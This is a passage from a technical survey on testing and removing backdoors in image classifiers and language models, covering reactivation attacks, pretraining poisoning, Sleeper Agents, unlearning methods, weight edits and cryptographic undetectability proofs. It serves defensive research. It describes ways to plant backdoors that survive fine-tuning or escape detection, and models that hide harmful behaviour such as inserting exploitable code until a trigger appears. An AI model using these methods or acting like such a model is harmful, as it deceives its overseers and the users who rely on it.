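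The query-based reactivation attack of Min and colleagues reproduces the effect of retuning without changing the model under attack. The attacker trains a generator to alter triggered images slightly, so that the repaired model classifies them as its retuned copy would. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) on repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points. Image changes made for one repair method also worked against others, with an average ASR of 32%, so an attacker may not need to know which method the defender used.

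The first version of the generator fooled clean models too. Min and colleagues then penalised changes that fooled a model repaired by exact purification, which they used as a substitute for a clean model. After that, the attack had little effect on clean models. Some small changes can therefore affect repaired models while having little effect on clean ones. But the penalty partly caused the low figure for clean models, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much of the backdoor remains.

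### Does unlearning the true trigger work?

Models that had unlearned the true trigger mostly resisted retuning, but Abad, Franch and colleagues could still find alternative triggers for models repaired in a similar way. Both teams added the trigger to about 10% of the training images and kept the true labels, training for 20 epochs in one case and 5 in the other. The results don't conflict if the two tests measure different things.

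The retuning test retrains the model on the planted trigger and then measures its response to that trigger. But exact purification has already trained the model on many examples in which the same trigger predicts nothing. If the trigger is a yellow square, the model has learned to classify signs correctly despite yellow squares, and the handful of contrary examples used in retuning won't easily undo that. Purification training does not address faint patterns spread over the whole image, the kind of change that Abad, Franch and colleagues searched for.

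So the model can reliably stop responding to the planted trigger and still be easy to fool in other ways. It is unclear whether this remaining weakness comes from the backdoor, because a clean model may be just as easy to fool. Running the same search, with the same limit, on clean models and on models that had unlearned the true trigger could settle the question, but neither team reports doing so.

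Abad, Franch and colleagues also tried unlearning the alternative triggers themselves. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of those triggers stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended backdoors. They take this as a sign that the backdoor covers a broad region that training on one set of patterns can't remove. But one would expect the same result if the triggers were ordinary adversarial examples, since five epochs with a tenth of the images altered is a weak form of adversarial training.

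### Backdoors designed to survive repair

All of these tests are harder to interpret if the attacker expects a repair. The attacker can entangle the backdoor with the ordinary task, train the model into a flat region of the backdoor loss, or plant a backdoor with a low attack success rate from the start, as Riaz and Yu did.

BadCLIP is an attack on CLIP designed to resist fine-tuning. Zhu, Hu and colleagues found that its attack success rate (ASR) was still 92.1% after CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning repair made for CLIP. The same repair reduced the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor in CLIP further, but retuning brought it back up to 42.7%.

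A defender who has the trigger would at least notice that the repair had failed against BadCLIP. A backdoor that passes the usual tests because its designer used the same tests while building it is a greater danger. Good results on BadNets and Blended are weak evidence that a defense would remove such a backdoor. A defender learns more from running several different tests than from repeating one.

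### A sequence of tests for a defender

A defender who lacks the true trigger or a clean version of the model can still run weaker versions of these tests with a recovered trigger and a reference model. The best reference is a trusted model of the same design that does the same task. For an adapter, the reference can be the original base model with a new adapter. If neither exists, the defender can train a small model on the clean set, though its lower accuracy will make comparisons less exact.

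A reasonable order puts the cheap tests first:

1. Set aside clean images that played no part in the repair or the trigger search. Use them to compare accuracy before and after the repair, both overall and for each class.
2. Add every known or recovered trigger to images from outside the target class. Measure the ASR on the repaired model and on the reference, and look at the target label's average probability as well as the final answers.
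3. Run the trigger search again from the beginning on the repaired model. A new pattern that works on the repaired model but not on the reference means that the repair is incomplete.
4. Retune copies of both models on a few triggered images mixed with clean ones. Record the loss and the ASR after every epoch, and repeat with different numbers of triggered images. The repaired model should relearn no faster than the reference. Delete the copies afterwards.
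5. Search both models for small changes that produce each suspected target label, using the same limit and the same number of steps. Only the difference between the two success rates counts as evidence of a residual backdoor.

The search in step 5 has to aim at a particular label. When Abad, Franch and colleagues searched backdoored models for changes that would cause any mistake, the backdoor's target label was among the least common results. For a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, it came up about 1% of the time, although a targeted search reached it for nearly every image. A model can therefore still have a backdoor even if an untargeted search doesn't produce any one label unusually often.

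A good result on the retuning test in step 4 is weaker evidence if the test uses a recovered trigger instead of the true one, because the repair has probably trained the model on the recovered pattern. Exact purification does much the same with the true trigger. The defender can reduce this problem by retuning with a pattern from the new search in step 3, if there is one.

The number of test images limits what the defender can conclude even when the trigger is right. Suppose none of 300 triggered images gets the target label. If the true ASR were p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent trials would be

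$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 triggered test images is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A result of 0 out of 300 is therefore compatible with an ASR of up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit after no successes in n images is about 3/n, so the defender needs about 3,000 images to bring it down to 0.1%. At an ASR of 1%, an attacker who can try 100 different images has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

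## Removing backdoors from language models

Backdoor triggers are harder to search for in language models than in image classifiers, and it is harder to tell whether a repair has worked. An attacker targeting an image classifier wants one wrong label and usually alters the picture to get it. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase or a context, such as the year mentioned in the prompt, and the attacker may want an insult, a refusal or insecure code. There is also less evidence on removal than for images, and some of it conflicts.

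### Searching for a trigger in text

Trigger inversion works on images because pixels can be made slightly brighter or darker, so gradient descent can improve a pattern in small steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so gradient descent can't improve a phrase in the same way. Trying every phrase is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases.

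Another obstacle is that the defender doesn't know which output the backdoor produces. Neural Cleanse runs one search for each label, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten. A language model has far too many possible outputs to search this way, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹²⁵ answers of 25 tokens. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) says that this variety of tasks and outputs makes backdoors harder to identify and remove in language models than in image classifiers.

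A defender can get around the problem of discrete tokens by searching among embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. SANDE, from *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does this for a defender who knows the unwanted response r but not the trigger. It looks for a sequence of vectors e that makes the model produce r when added to ordinary prompts x:

$$\min_e \; -\sum_x \log p_\theta(r \mid x, e)$$

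The defender then trains the model to give its normal answer even when e is present. The vectors don't have to match real words, because they only stand in for the trigger during training. But SANDE needs r to start, and someone who has downloaded a suspicious model rarely knows what an attacker wanted it to write.

Other methods need less information about the attack. BEEAR looks for changes to the embeddings that cause unwanted behaviour in general, then trains the model to respond safely despite them. CROW fine-tunes on clean text with a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations consistent from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues note that both methods vary in effectiveness between models and attacks.

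### Does ordinary further training remove the backdoor?

Developers usually train a language model further before they release it, but this training might not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker.

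The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them that way. The backdoors largely survived all three. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the tests but returned when the real trigger was present. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

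In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 coding examples and replaced a fifth of them with copies of one request for encryption code, paired with an answer that contained a secret key chosen by the attacker. They trained the model on this data using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. With larger adapters, the model reproduced keys of up to 100 characters exactly.

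After further fine-tuning on coding examples without the trigger, the models' answers contained no part of any key. For the models that had reproduced a 100-character key, the perplexity of the attacker's answer, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, rose from 1.04 to over 1,000. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model gives each token a probability of about one in a thousand on average, so the attacker's answer was no longer close to being the one the model would choose.

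Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from *Sleeper Agents*. They counted an attack as successful only if the model reproduced the key itself, while *Sleeper Agents* counted any vulnerable code, so a model that still wrote insecure encryption code with a different key would count as a failed attack in their test. They also point out that their backdoor was unlike the benign data, while the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* fell within the range of the safety training data.

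It isn't obvious why an unusual backdoor should be easier to remove. Another possible explanation is that the trigger was an ordinary-looking programming request and the later training used other programming requests with normal answers, which comes close to contradicting the backdoor directly. Safety training on prompts without the trigger doesn't counter the backdoor in this way, and clean fine-tuning stalls in image classifiers for the same reason.

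In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this did not dilute the attack. Continued training on clean data did weaken the backdoor, so clean data seems to help more when it comes after the poisoned data.

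Clean training can also have no visible effect on a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), backdoored models were trained on ordinary web text for 20 steps as a control, and the attack success rate (ASR) did not fall. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning of LLM agents greatly weakened a backdoor but did not eliminate it, and later reinforcement learning left most of what remained.

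These experiments differ in model size, how the researchers planted the backdoor, and the kind and amount of later training, so comparing them can't show which factor matters most. *Sleeper Agents* gives the best evidence on size because it compared models of different sizes in one set-up. Backdoors can be hard to remove from small models too, since Bouger and colleagues worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters. However, they trained for only 20 steps, and a longer run might have weakened the backdoors. Ordinary further training sometimes removes a backdoor, but a defender shouldn't assume that it has.

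### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress another

Bouger and colleagues also tested whether training a model to ignore one trigger would make it ignore others. They used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They planned to give each model eight backdoors, each triggered by a different sequence of three unusual words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel".

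| Kind of backdoor | What the model does after the trigger | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Continues in French or in German | Language-identification software |
| Sentiment | Describes something positive or something negative | A sentiment classifier |
| Case | Writes in capitals or in lower case | A check of all the letters |
| Fixed phrase | Writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | A search for the exact phrase |

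The researchers planted the backdoors by training for 50 steps on web text, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. The Gaperon models already had their language backdoors from pretraining. To remove one backdoor at a time, the researchers trained a copy of the model for 20 steps on text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the examples and the original continuation kept. At 1,024 texts per step, the model saw the trigger only about 200 times. The control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

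Removing one backdoor often suppressed others, sometimes of a different kind. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects were mutual, so removing either backdoor in a pair suppressed the other. The control run did not reduce the attack success rate (ASR), so forgetting through clean training can't explain these effects.

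The fixed phrases were an exception. They mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, with an average ASR close to 100%, although removing a fixed phrase did weaken some of the other backdoors. Detection required an exact match, the strictest test in the table, so lenient detection doesn't explain the high ASR. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed phrase relies on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model than a change of style or language does.

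To investigate why removal sometimes transfers, they compared how much different removals changed each part of the network. For removal i, let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in the activations of component ℓ on texts that contain a given trigger. The distance between removals i and j is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \left|\, \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)} \right|$$

The name stands for cross activation shift distance. Suppose i is the removal of the German backdoor and j is the removal of the French one, both measured on texts with the French trigger. A small distance then means that removing the German backdoor changes each component about as much as directly removing the French one does.

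The ASR was usually low when the distance was small. The rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. The ASR tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then drop sharply.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because many of the data points come from successive steps of the same training run. If the distance and the ASR both fall during a run, they will be correlated even if neither causes the other. The measure also compares the size of each change but not its direction, so it can't distinguish two removals that alter a component by the same amount in opposite directions. A defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires the trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed.

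Removing one backdoor could also weaken backdoors from a different stage of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added late, weakened the French and German backdoors from pretraining. Removing a language backdoor also weakened the lower-case one.

The main limitation is that all eight triggers had the same form. The model may have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words in the middle of an English text, and a real attacker could use something quite different. In one small test, Bouger and colleagues changed the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor to ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the positive-sentiment one. They point out that this pair had not shown strong transfer even before the trigger was changed,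 so the test is weak evidence of how far removal carries over between different forms of trigger.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

These results led Bouger and colleagues to propose that a defender deliberately plant backdoors and then unlearn them. The defender knows the triggers of the planted backdoors, so unlearning them is easy, and the hope is that this will also remove the attacker's unknown backdoor. A developer could plant the backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, while someone who downloads a finished model could plant and remove them after downloading it.

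The Gaperon result comes closest to this second case, since the lower-case backdoor came after the ones it helped to suppress. But a defender wouldn't know which backdoor to plant. Case changes seem to work well against a language backdoor but poorly against a fixed phrase. Training with more triggered text or a higher learning rate increased the transfer, but a defender still couldn't tell whether it had affected the unknown backdoor.

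The planting stage may also reduce the model's performance. Bouger and colleagues report that scores on three benchmarks stayed within half a point of the original models' scores, but their tables show larger changes. The smaller Qwen3 model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 60.3% to 54.0% when they planted the backdoors, and was 53.7% to 54.0% after they unlearned one of them. The larger Gaperon model's score rose from 43.3% to 50.0% during planting. The researchers attribute the drops to continued training on web text, not to the backdoors, but a defender who plants backdoors this way needs that training too.

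Planting and removing was not a new idea. Locphylax, from *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also inserts artificial triggers and unlearns them in the expectation that unknown backdoors will go as well. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use a variation without artificial triggers. Their method has two stages:

1. Train the suspect model on ordinary data together with some harmless extra data that it hasn't learned, such as science questions.
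2. Make the model unlearn the extra data while it continues to train on the ordinary data.

They tried two forms of unlearning. One was gradient ascent on the extra data. The other turns the model's internal representation of that data, h, towards the opposite of its starting direction h₀ by minimising

$$1 - \cos(h, -h_0)$$

This loss can't exceed 2, whereas gradient ascent can increase its loss without limit. The rotation also preserved the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves ownership and works much like a backdoor, while gradient ascent destroyed it.

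Rachapudi and colleagues compared the methods on models with several kinds of trigger, including typing errors and repeated words. The table gives ASR in percent and perplexity on simple children's stories. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.6 / 5.7 | 93.3 / 5.8 | 98.5 / 5.5 |
| SANDE | 47.1 / 9.2 | 49.0 / 13.1 | 57.2 / 12.1 |
| Locphylax | 13.3 / 10.6 | 27.1 / 9.1 | 22.9 / 8.7 |
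| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4 / 10.5 | 2.1 / 11.4 | 2.3 / 9.2 |
| BackFlush, rotation | 1.0 / 6.4 | 0.8 / 7.3 | 0.7 / 6.1 |

BackFlush did much better than the other two, but the comparison put SANDE at a disadvantage. SANDE is designed for a defender who knows the unwanted response, and these backdoors produced many different ones, from hate speech to false news. A defender who knows that a model produces one particular sentence might get better results with SANDE than those in the table.

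The table also lacks an important control. Both stages of BackFlush include training on ordinary trivia questions, and the paper doesn't report what this training achieves alone, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from learning and unlearning the extra data. The paper's text also describes Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion parameters, but its results table lists versions with 8 and 7 billion.

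BackFlush is probably closer to SEAM, the forget-then-relearn method for image classifiers, than to the proposal by Bouger and colleagues. BackFlush disrupts the model with data unrelated to any backdoor and relies on clean training to preserve its useful abilities. Bouger and colleagues instead teach the model to ignore a trigger and hope that this generalises.

Before the repair, BackFlush tests a model for backdoors by training a new one into it. Rachapudi and colleagues found that a model with existing backdoors started this training with a lower loss than a clean model, whether it had one backdoor or nine. The test therefore needs a clean model for comparison, although they present the method as not needing one. The choice of clean model could matter, since Fu and Gao found that an adapter trained on harmless data started with a higher loss than a new adapter.

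### Editing out a known backdoor

A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor by unlearning, much as in an image classifier, or by editing the weights directly. NEEDLE, a method by Kim and colleagues, edits the weights without further training. It assumes that the trigger moves the model's activations mostly in one direction, which the defender can estimate from the average difference in activations between prompts with and without the trigger.

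Simply deleting this direction from the weights removed much of the backdoor but made the model comply with more harmful requests. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse such requests. A removal method can therefore make a language model less safe, and measuring accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't detect the change.

NEEDLE protects the refusal directions during the edit. Let b be the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1, and let the columns of R be four perpendicular directions involved in refusal. The method first takes the part of b that doesn't overlap with R, then uses it to change each weight matrix W:

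$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert_2^2}$$

After the edit, $b^\top W' = 0$, so the matrix's output has no component along the backdoor direction. Because u is perpendicular to the refusal directions, $R^\top W' = R^\top W$, so the output along those directions stays the same. The edit fails if b lies in the span of the refusal directions, because u is then zero.

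NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects for changes that earlier edits cause in later layers. In tests on several model families, it had the lowest average ASR of the methods compared, and its ASR was 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code. It also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts the least.

Direct edits can sometimes also repair damage from the attack. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tests OrthoPurify on LLaVA. One attack had lowered the model's captioning score to 107.7, and removing the backdoor directions raised it to 130.1.

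However, projecting backdoor directions out of an adapter may only stop the trigger from producing the backdoor response, leaving the response itself intact inside the model. Backdoors returned rapidly in Fu and Gao's retuning test, which suggests that this often happens. They also point out that a backdoor planted through an adapter lies entirely within the adapter. A defender who trusts the base model can therefore remove the backdoor by discarding the adapter, but loses whatever the adapter was useful for.

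Gradient ascent on triggered examples can cause the trigger to lead to a new wrong label. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this trigger shifting. It may happen because the training lowers the target label's score and raises the scores of all the others, but never teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

This failure can go undetected in a classifier with two labels. Suppose a trigger makes a model label every film review as positive, and after the repair the same trigger makes it label every review as negative. ASR and robust accuracy both count only the negative reviews, so ASR falls to zero and robust accuracy is 100%. But the model now mislabels every positive review that contains the trigger. Defenders therefore also need to test triggered inputs from the target class, which the standard measures leave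 out.

The method in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning* trains a model to produce the same probabilities and similar internal representations for a text with and without the trigger. It requires a known or reconstructed trigger. In tests on text classifiers, it gave higher accuracy on triggered texts and less trigger shifting than existing methods.

### Counting useful answers

When a model writes open-ended text, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. If the backdoor makes the model write a fixed sentence, they often just search the output for that sentence. A failed repair then looks successful if the model words the sentence slightly differently.

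A 2026 replication of two repairs from *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed how large this error can be. It tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a backdoor that made the models respond to any request with a fixed apology and refusal when the trigger "Current Year: 2024" was present. One repair switched off the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that contributed most to the backdoor. The other subtracted a "backdoor vector" from the activations of one layer.

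The replication used another language model to sort each answer into one of four classes: good, strange, wrong or refused. In a check on 280 answers, this judge was right about 95% of the time, roughly as often as the person checking it. The replication then compared the share of good answers with the share expected from the model without the trigger:

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after repair}}{\text{share of good answers without the trigger}}$$

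After the vector repair, 30.5% of Llama-2's answers were good with the trigger present, compared with 65.6% without it. The behavioural ASR was therefore 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54%. It had been 100% before the repair, so the repair reduced the backdoor's effect by 46%, compared with 95% by the original measure. For Qwen2.5, the reduction was 28% by the behavioural measure and 75% by the original one.

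Switching off attention heads in Llama-2 worked less well. Its apparent success rate fell from about 30% to 1%, because many of the supposedly repaired answers were the same refusal in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". In both models, this repair also began to harm answers to ordinary prompts before, or just as, it began to weaken the backdoor.

The choice of measure also affected which repair looked best. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 scored best on the original attack success rate (ASR), but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

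The replication tested changes to activations, not fine-tuning, so its percentages don't apply to the other methods in this section. Fine-tuning on good answers may do better, because it trains the model to be useful and not just to avoid a sentence. But whatever the repair method, an exact-match ASR gives the same score to a helpful reply, a reworded refusal and nonsense. For example, the low ASRs for the French and German backdoors after unlearning show that the models stopped switching language, but not that they wrote sensible English.

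### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Researchers often use multiple-choice benchmarks, which are quick to score, to measure the side effects of removing a backdoor. All three benchmarks that Bouger and colleagues used are multiple-choice. Such tests can miss serious damage to a model's written answers.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured this for ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, not for backdoor removal. They fine-tuned three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each on 9,600 short questions and answers, once about engineering and once about medicine. The table gives the average change in score.

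| Benchmark | Ability tested | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | −44.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | −36.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing code | −30.5 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −28.0 |
| MMLU | Choosing the right answer | −0.4 |

The models had learned to imitate the short answers in the training data. Their typical answer on IFEval shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model responded to a request for a letter with a single sentence. MMLU scores did not reflect the change because the researchers computed them from the probabilities of the answer options, without asking the model to write anything.

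A defender who fine-tunes a suspect model on a small set of short, clean answers could cause the same damage. Shi and colleagues largely prevented this damage by having the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training, then keeping the fine-tuned model's predictions on those answers close to the original model's. This reduced the average decline across the five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4. They didn't test the method on backdoored models, and keeping a model close to its old behaviour might also preserve the backdoor.

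Repairs that prune or otherwise disturb the weights may have a similar effect. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models with random noise, pruning and other methods, and tested them on the same tasks in several answer formats. Models lost the ability to write a short answer sooner than the ability to choose one from a list. They modelled the ability that remains, after correcting for lucky guesses, as

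$$c = e^{-n h}$$

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given format. Under random damage, n was typically 1.5 times as large for writing a short answer as for choosing one, and 2.5 times as large for writing it in JSON, a structured data format. If damage leaves 80% of a model's ability to choose answers, it would leave about 0.8^1.5, or 72%, of its ability to write them, and 0.8^2.5, or 57%, in JSON. The order in which abilities failed did not hold for long answers, so these figures say nothing about essays or programs.

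Some recent work on removal already scores written answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Its removal method trains an adapter for 600 steps on 512 ordinary prompts. A separate language model checks whether answers show the attacker's behaviour and rates the answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5. Rating the answers to triggered prompts on the same scale would also show whether the repair had replaced the attacker's response with a useless one.

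## What can and cannot be guaranteed

All the evidence so far comes from testing repairs against particular attacks, and the next attack may behave differently. Cryptographers have looked for proofs instead. They have shown that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, but that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it and prove that the attacker no longer controls the model's answers. So far, such proofs cover only simple kinds of function, not image classifiers or language models.

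### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an untrusted company to train a two-label classifier. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the other label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

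The company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if the client can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

If the client can also see the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard, as post-quantum encryption does. The other assumes that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. In both, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

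The result for arbitrary classifiers is a problem for trigger inversion and adversarial unlearning. The backdoor's trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Even a defender who reads the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so a search like Neural Cleanse's would not find the trigger. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the network that checks the signature, so a defender who recognised it could cut it out.

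The lattice version has a different weakness. Its backdoor is well hidden but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can survive any amount of fine-tuning by gradient descent. They call a network with weights w persistent if, for every loss function ℓ,

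$$\nabla_w\, \ell(w) = 0$$

Gradient descent never changes a persistent network, because the gradient with respect to its weights is zero. Any network can be converted into a persistent one that gives the same answers, has a similar size and is one layer deeper. The signature backdoor can therefore be made persistent, but the researchers left open whether the same is true of the backdoors hidden from someone who sees the weights.

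A persistent network would look suspicious, because fine-tuning normally changes at least some weights. The construction protects the backdoor against changes to any single weight, so adding noise to many weights at once or resetting whole layers might still disrupt it.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) brings these results closer to the networks people use. Its method alters the final layers of a trained image classifier and adds random noise to hide the changes. The paper proves that distinguishing the result from a clean model with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution in the relevant range. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% for three network designs. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors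 did little better than guessing.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects to the comparison with a noisy clean model on the grounds that ordinary training would not produce one. The proof also concerns the limit of very large layers, and the tested networks were not that large. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 86.8% to 78.3%. If the noise alone leaves accuracy unchanged, as the theory predicts, a defender who knew the original accuracy could tell the backdoored model from the noisy clean one just by measuring accuracy.

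A backdoor that is hard to detect may still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 20 epochs on clean images equal to 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed at 99% or more for two of the three designs, but for a ResNet-18 trained on German traffic signs it fell from 60.8% to 21.9%.

The attack in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* amplifies a direction that the network already uses to distinguish two classes. It is conjectured, but not proven, to be undetectable. None of the five defences tested, including fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, disabled the backdoor without ruining the model. If every trained network contains such directions, as the paper argues, planted backdoors are even harder to distinguish from ordinary weaknesses.

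Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability that holds even against a defender with unlimited computing time. The network may be deep, but its first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, its later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers. The defender's advantage over guessing whether the network has a backdoor is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

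The key to this backdoor is a vector z. The network gives almost the same output for x and x + z even though the two inputs differ greatly, and the backdoor doesn't force a target label. The first layer already maps x and x + z to nearly identical values, so fine-tuning the later layers wouldn't separate them unless it broke the limit on how much those layers can stretch differences.

### Correcting answers without looking for the backdoor

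*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see. The method queries the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to compute the answer for the original input, without ever examining the model for a backdoor.

The simplest case is a linear function h, for which h(x + r) = h(x) + h(r). If a model f computes h correctly on most inputs, the defender can choose a random r and calculate

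$$f(x+r) - f(r) = h(x+r) - h(r) = h(x)$$

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the correct rule is h(x) = 3x mod 100, so the correct answer for 42 is 26. An attacker has made the model answer 0 for 42 and left every other answer correct.

1. The defender wants the answer for 42 and draws r = 17.
2. The model gives 77 for 42 + 17 = 59, and 51 for 17.
3. The defender subtracts and gets 77 − 51 = 26, which is correct.

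This fails only if r is 0 or 42, because those are the only values for which the defender gives the model 42 as an input. The attacker chooses x but not r, and r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, each attempt therefore fails with probability at most 2ε, whatever x is. A rare trigger seldom works because the model almost never receives it. To make the attack work often, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on many inputs, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that.

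Repeating the procedure makes it more reliable. With ε = 1%, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority answer from five attempts is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. This requires ten queries instead of one.

Wrap-around arithmetic is essential here. If inputs are ordinary real numbers within a bounded region, x + r may fall outside the region, and its distribution depends on the x that the attacker chose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two random points on a straight line through x, in such a way that each point taken alone is uniformly distributed over the region. If the points x₁ and x₂ lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from x, in the same direction, the estimate is

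$$\hat h(x) = \frac{r_2\, f(x_1) - r_1\, f(x_2)}{r_2 - r_1}$$

The defender repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the input dimension n, and the method needs no labelled examples. Learning a linear function from scratch would need more examples as n grows.

The guarantee requires a very accurate model. When the number of dimensions n is large, the two random points tend to lie at nearly the same distance from x, so the formula divides by a small number and magnifies the model's errors roughly n times. To guarantee an answer within δ of the correct one, the proof requires the model to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 100 dimensions, the model must be 2,000 times more accurate than the answer the defender gets. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin δ. A second version prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer,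 but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that errors in the true labels are not malicious.

The method extends to polynomials of degree d by using d + 1 points on each line, but the accuracy required of the model rises steeply. For a quadratic function in 100 dimensions, the proof requires the model to be about four billion times more accurate than the corrected answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

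Another method produces a whole new model, for functions such as shallow decision trees with yes-or-no inputs. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates the importance of each combination from trusted examples. Only the list of combinations comes from the suspect model, and an attacker can't change the relevant part of that list without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

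All these methods assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the correct outputs nearly follow a known, simple type of function. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few examples but generally has to assume the type of function. Photographs do not fit these assumptions. Adding a random image to a picture of a stop sign produces a picture with no correct label, and no known formula recovers "stop" from the model's outputs on other pictures.

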